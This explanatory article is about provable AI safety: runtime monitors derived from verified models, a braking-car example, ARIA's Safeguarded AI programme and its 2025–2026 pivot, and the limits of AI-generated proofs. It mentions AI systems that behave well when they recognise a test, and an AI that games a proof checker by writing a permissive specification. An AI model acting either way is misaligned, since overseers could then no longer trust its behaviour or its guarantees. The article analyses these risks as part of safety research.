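The proof that the car never hits the obstacle uses the slack *s* = *d* − *v*² / 10, which is zero when braking begins. If the car slows at 5 m/s², each metre it travels reduces both *d* and *v*² / 10 by 1, so the slack stays at zero. Harder braking increases the slack. When the car has stopped, *v* is zero and the gap *d* equals the slack, so the gap cannot be negative.

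On a wet road, the same car might slow at only 3 m/s² and need 400 / 6, or about 67 metres, to stop. Each metre of travel reduces *v*² / 10 by only 0.6, so the slack falls by 0.4 metres and becomes negative at once. The car hits the obstacle at about 46 kilometres per hour. The proof contains no error, but one of its assumptions is false on the wet road.

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex, a method that derives runtime monitors from verified models of this kind, in which a computer makes decisions and physics determines what happens between them. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula about two successive measurements. If the formula is true, the model allows the system to go from the first measurement to the second. The derivation comes with a proof, so engineers do not have to trust a handwritten check. While the car is braking, the condition on its speed would be roughly

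*v*⁺ ≤ *v* − 5*t*, unless the car has already stopped,

where *v* is the speed at one measurement and *v*⁺ the speed *t* seconds later. As long as every pair of measurements passes, the car is behaving as the model allows and the safety theorem applies to what it has done so far.

Half a second after the car starts to brake on the wet road, the model allows a speed of at most 17.5 metres per second. The car is still doing 18.5, so the monitor detects the mismatch. By then the obstacle is 30 metres away and the car needs 57 metres to stop. The shortfall of about 27 metres was the same when braking began, so even an instant warning would have come too late.

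ModelPlex can also check a controller's decision before it takes effect and substitute a safe one, which helps when the controller makes a mistake. In this case, the controller did what its designers had proved safe, and any replacement that relied on the same brakes would also fail.

The car therefore needs evidence about the road's grip before depending on it. It might estimate grip from how the tyres slip in ordinary driving, or treat rain as a warning. If it detects early enough that it can brake at only 3 m/s², it can start braking 67 metres away, or slow to 15 m/s when it can see only 40 metres ahead.

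Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. They want a backup system with weaker assumptions that can bring the car to a safe state. The main controller has to hand over while the backup can still do this. A backup that assumes braking at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the car can use the shorter 40-metre distance only if it has already confirmed that the road is dry. Assuming 3 m/s² all the time would be simpler, but the car would keep longer gaps on dry roads and still fail on ice, where braking at 1 m/s² would take 200 metres.

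Monitoring the AI assistant is harder than monitoring a car, which can measure its speed many times a second. Harm from the assistant's bad advice may appear weeks later, and nobody may connect it to the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about AI systems that behave well during tests because they recognise that they are being tested. A system that behaved as predicted until it had a chance to do serious damage would give a monitor no useful warning.

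### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Its plan, published in 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries behind a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

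ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 on theory. ARIA asked these teams to define languages for writing world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates, and intended the work to result in a single dissertation-length document. Other teams were to build software to store and check these objects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams received funding for applications. One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

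ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but cancelled this part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon be developed without its funding, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the funds to the tools.

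ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. Rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. In the revised May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

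The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove properties of software and hardware in real use, including systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to its funding page, also called *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA requires teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they consider. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break each verified system, which is sensible because attackers may exploit an assumption that the provers never wrote down.

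The change moved ARIA's programme from physical systems towards software, where the world model is smaller and people can write more of the specification exactly. ARIA did not give a failure of the mathematics as a reason for the change. As a precedent, Ammann cites a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

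ARIA describes the tools as work in progress, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. So far ARIA has reported new theory, prototypes and funded projects, but no deployed AI system with a proven guarantee about its effects on the physical world.

### What cheaper proofs leave to do

Much of the optimism about these proposals comes from AI's progress at writing proofs. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and they predicted that AI would soon make both much easier. Later projects, such as lean-zip and Category Labs' work with AI agents, support that prediction.

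The cost of a proof can fall this far because a machine can check the result. An AI can try thousands of wrong proofs at little risk because the checker rejects them. In the interview about ARIA's change of plan, Dalrymple said that a proof checker also gives AI models better feedback during training than ordinary tests do, because a program can pass a handful of tests and still fail on other inputs. Repairing old proofs after a code change should become cheaper for the same reason.

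Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is true in logic, but bugs have led the proof checker Lean to accept false proofs. Anyone who lets an untrusted AI write proofs has to put more work into the checker. Checking proofs also takes computer time, and some libcrux modules are slow to check.

A proof checker cannot test whether a specification describes what people want. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, it can pass the check by writing a specification that permits almost anything. Ammann's plan acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People would have to examine those parts most carefully.

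Suppose a project needs one month to settle the specification and world model and nine months to prove the code correct. If AI speeds up the proof 100 times, the total falls from ten months to about 1.1. The whole project is only about nine times faster, and over 90% of the remaining time goes to the specification and world model. That work may also grow, because AI agents produce far more code that needs a specification.

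Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions differ. ARIA is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. In Smith's factoring example, an AI could quickly point out that the specification allows 1 × 14. A person would still have to decide that this answer is unwanted, and notice if the AI had missed −1 × −14.

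World models often lack necessary measurements. Language models can write candidate world models as programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to save a lot of work, but they consider making such models accurate one of the main challenges. Reasoning about a car's software cannot reveal how well its tyres grip a wet road. Engineers have to test tyres on roads, decide which conditions to include, and keep checking whether the results still apply.

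Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. If every car left a gap of 67 metres instead of 40, there would be fewer collisions in the rain, but fewer cars would fit on the road. An AI could prove that a controller keeps either distance, but the people who use the road would have to choose between them.
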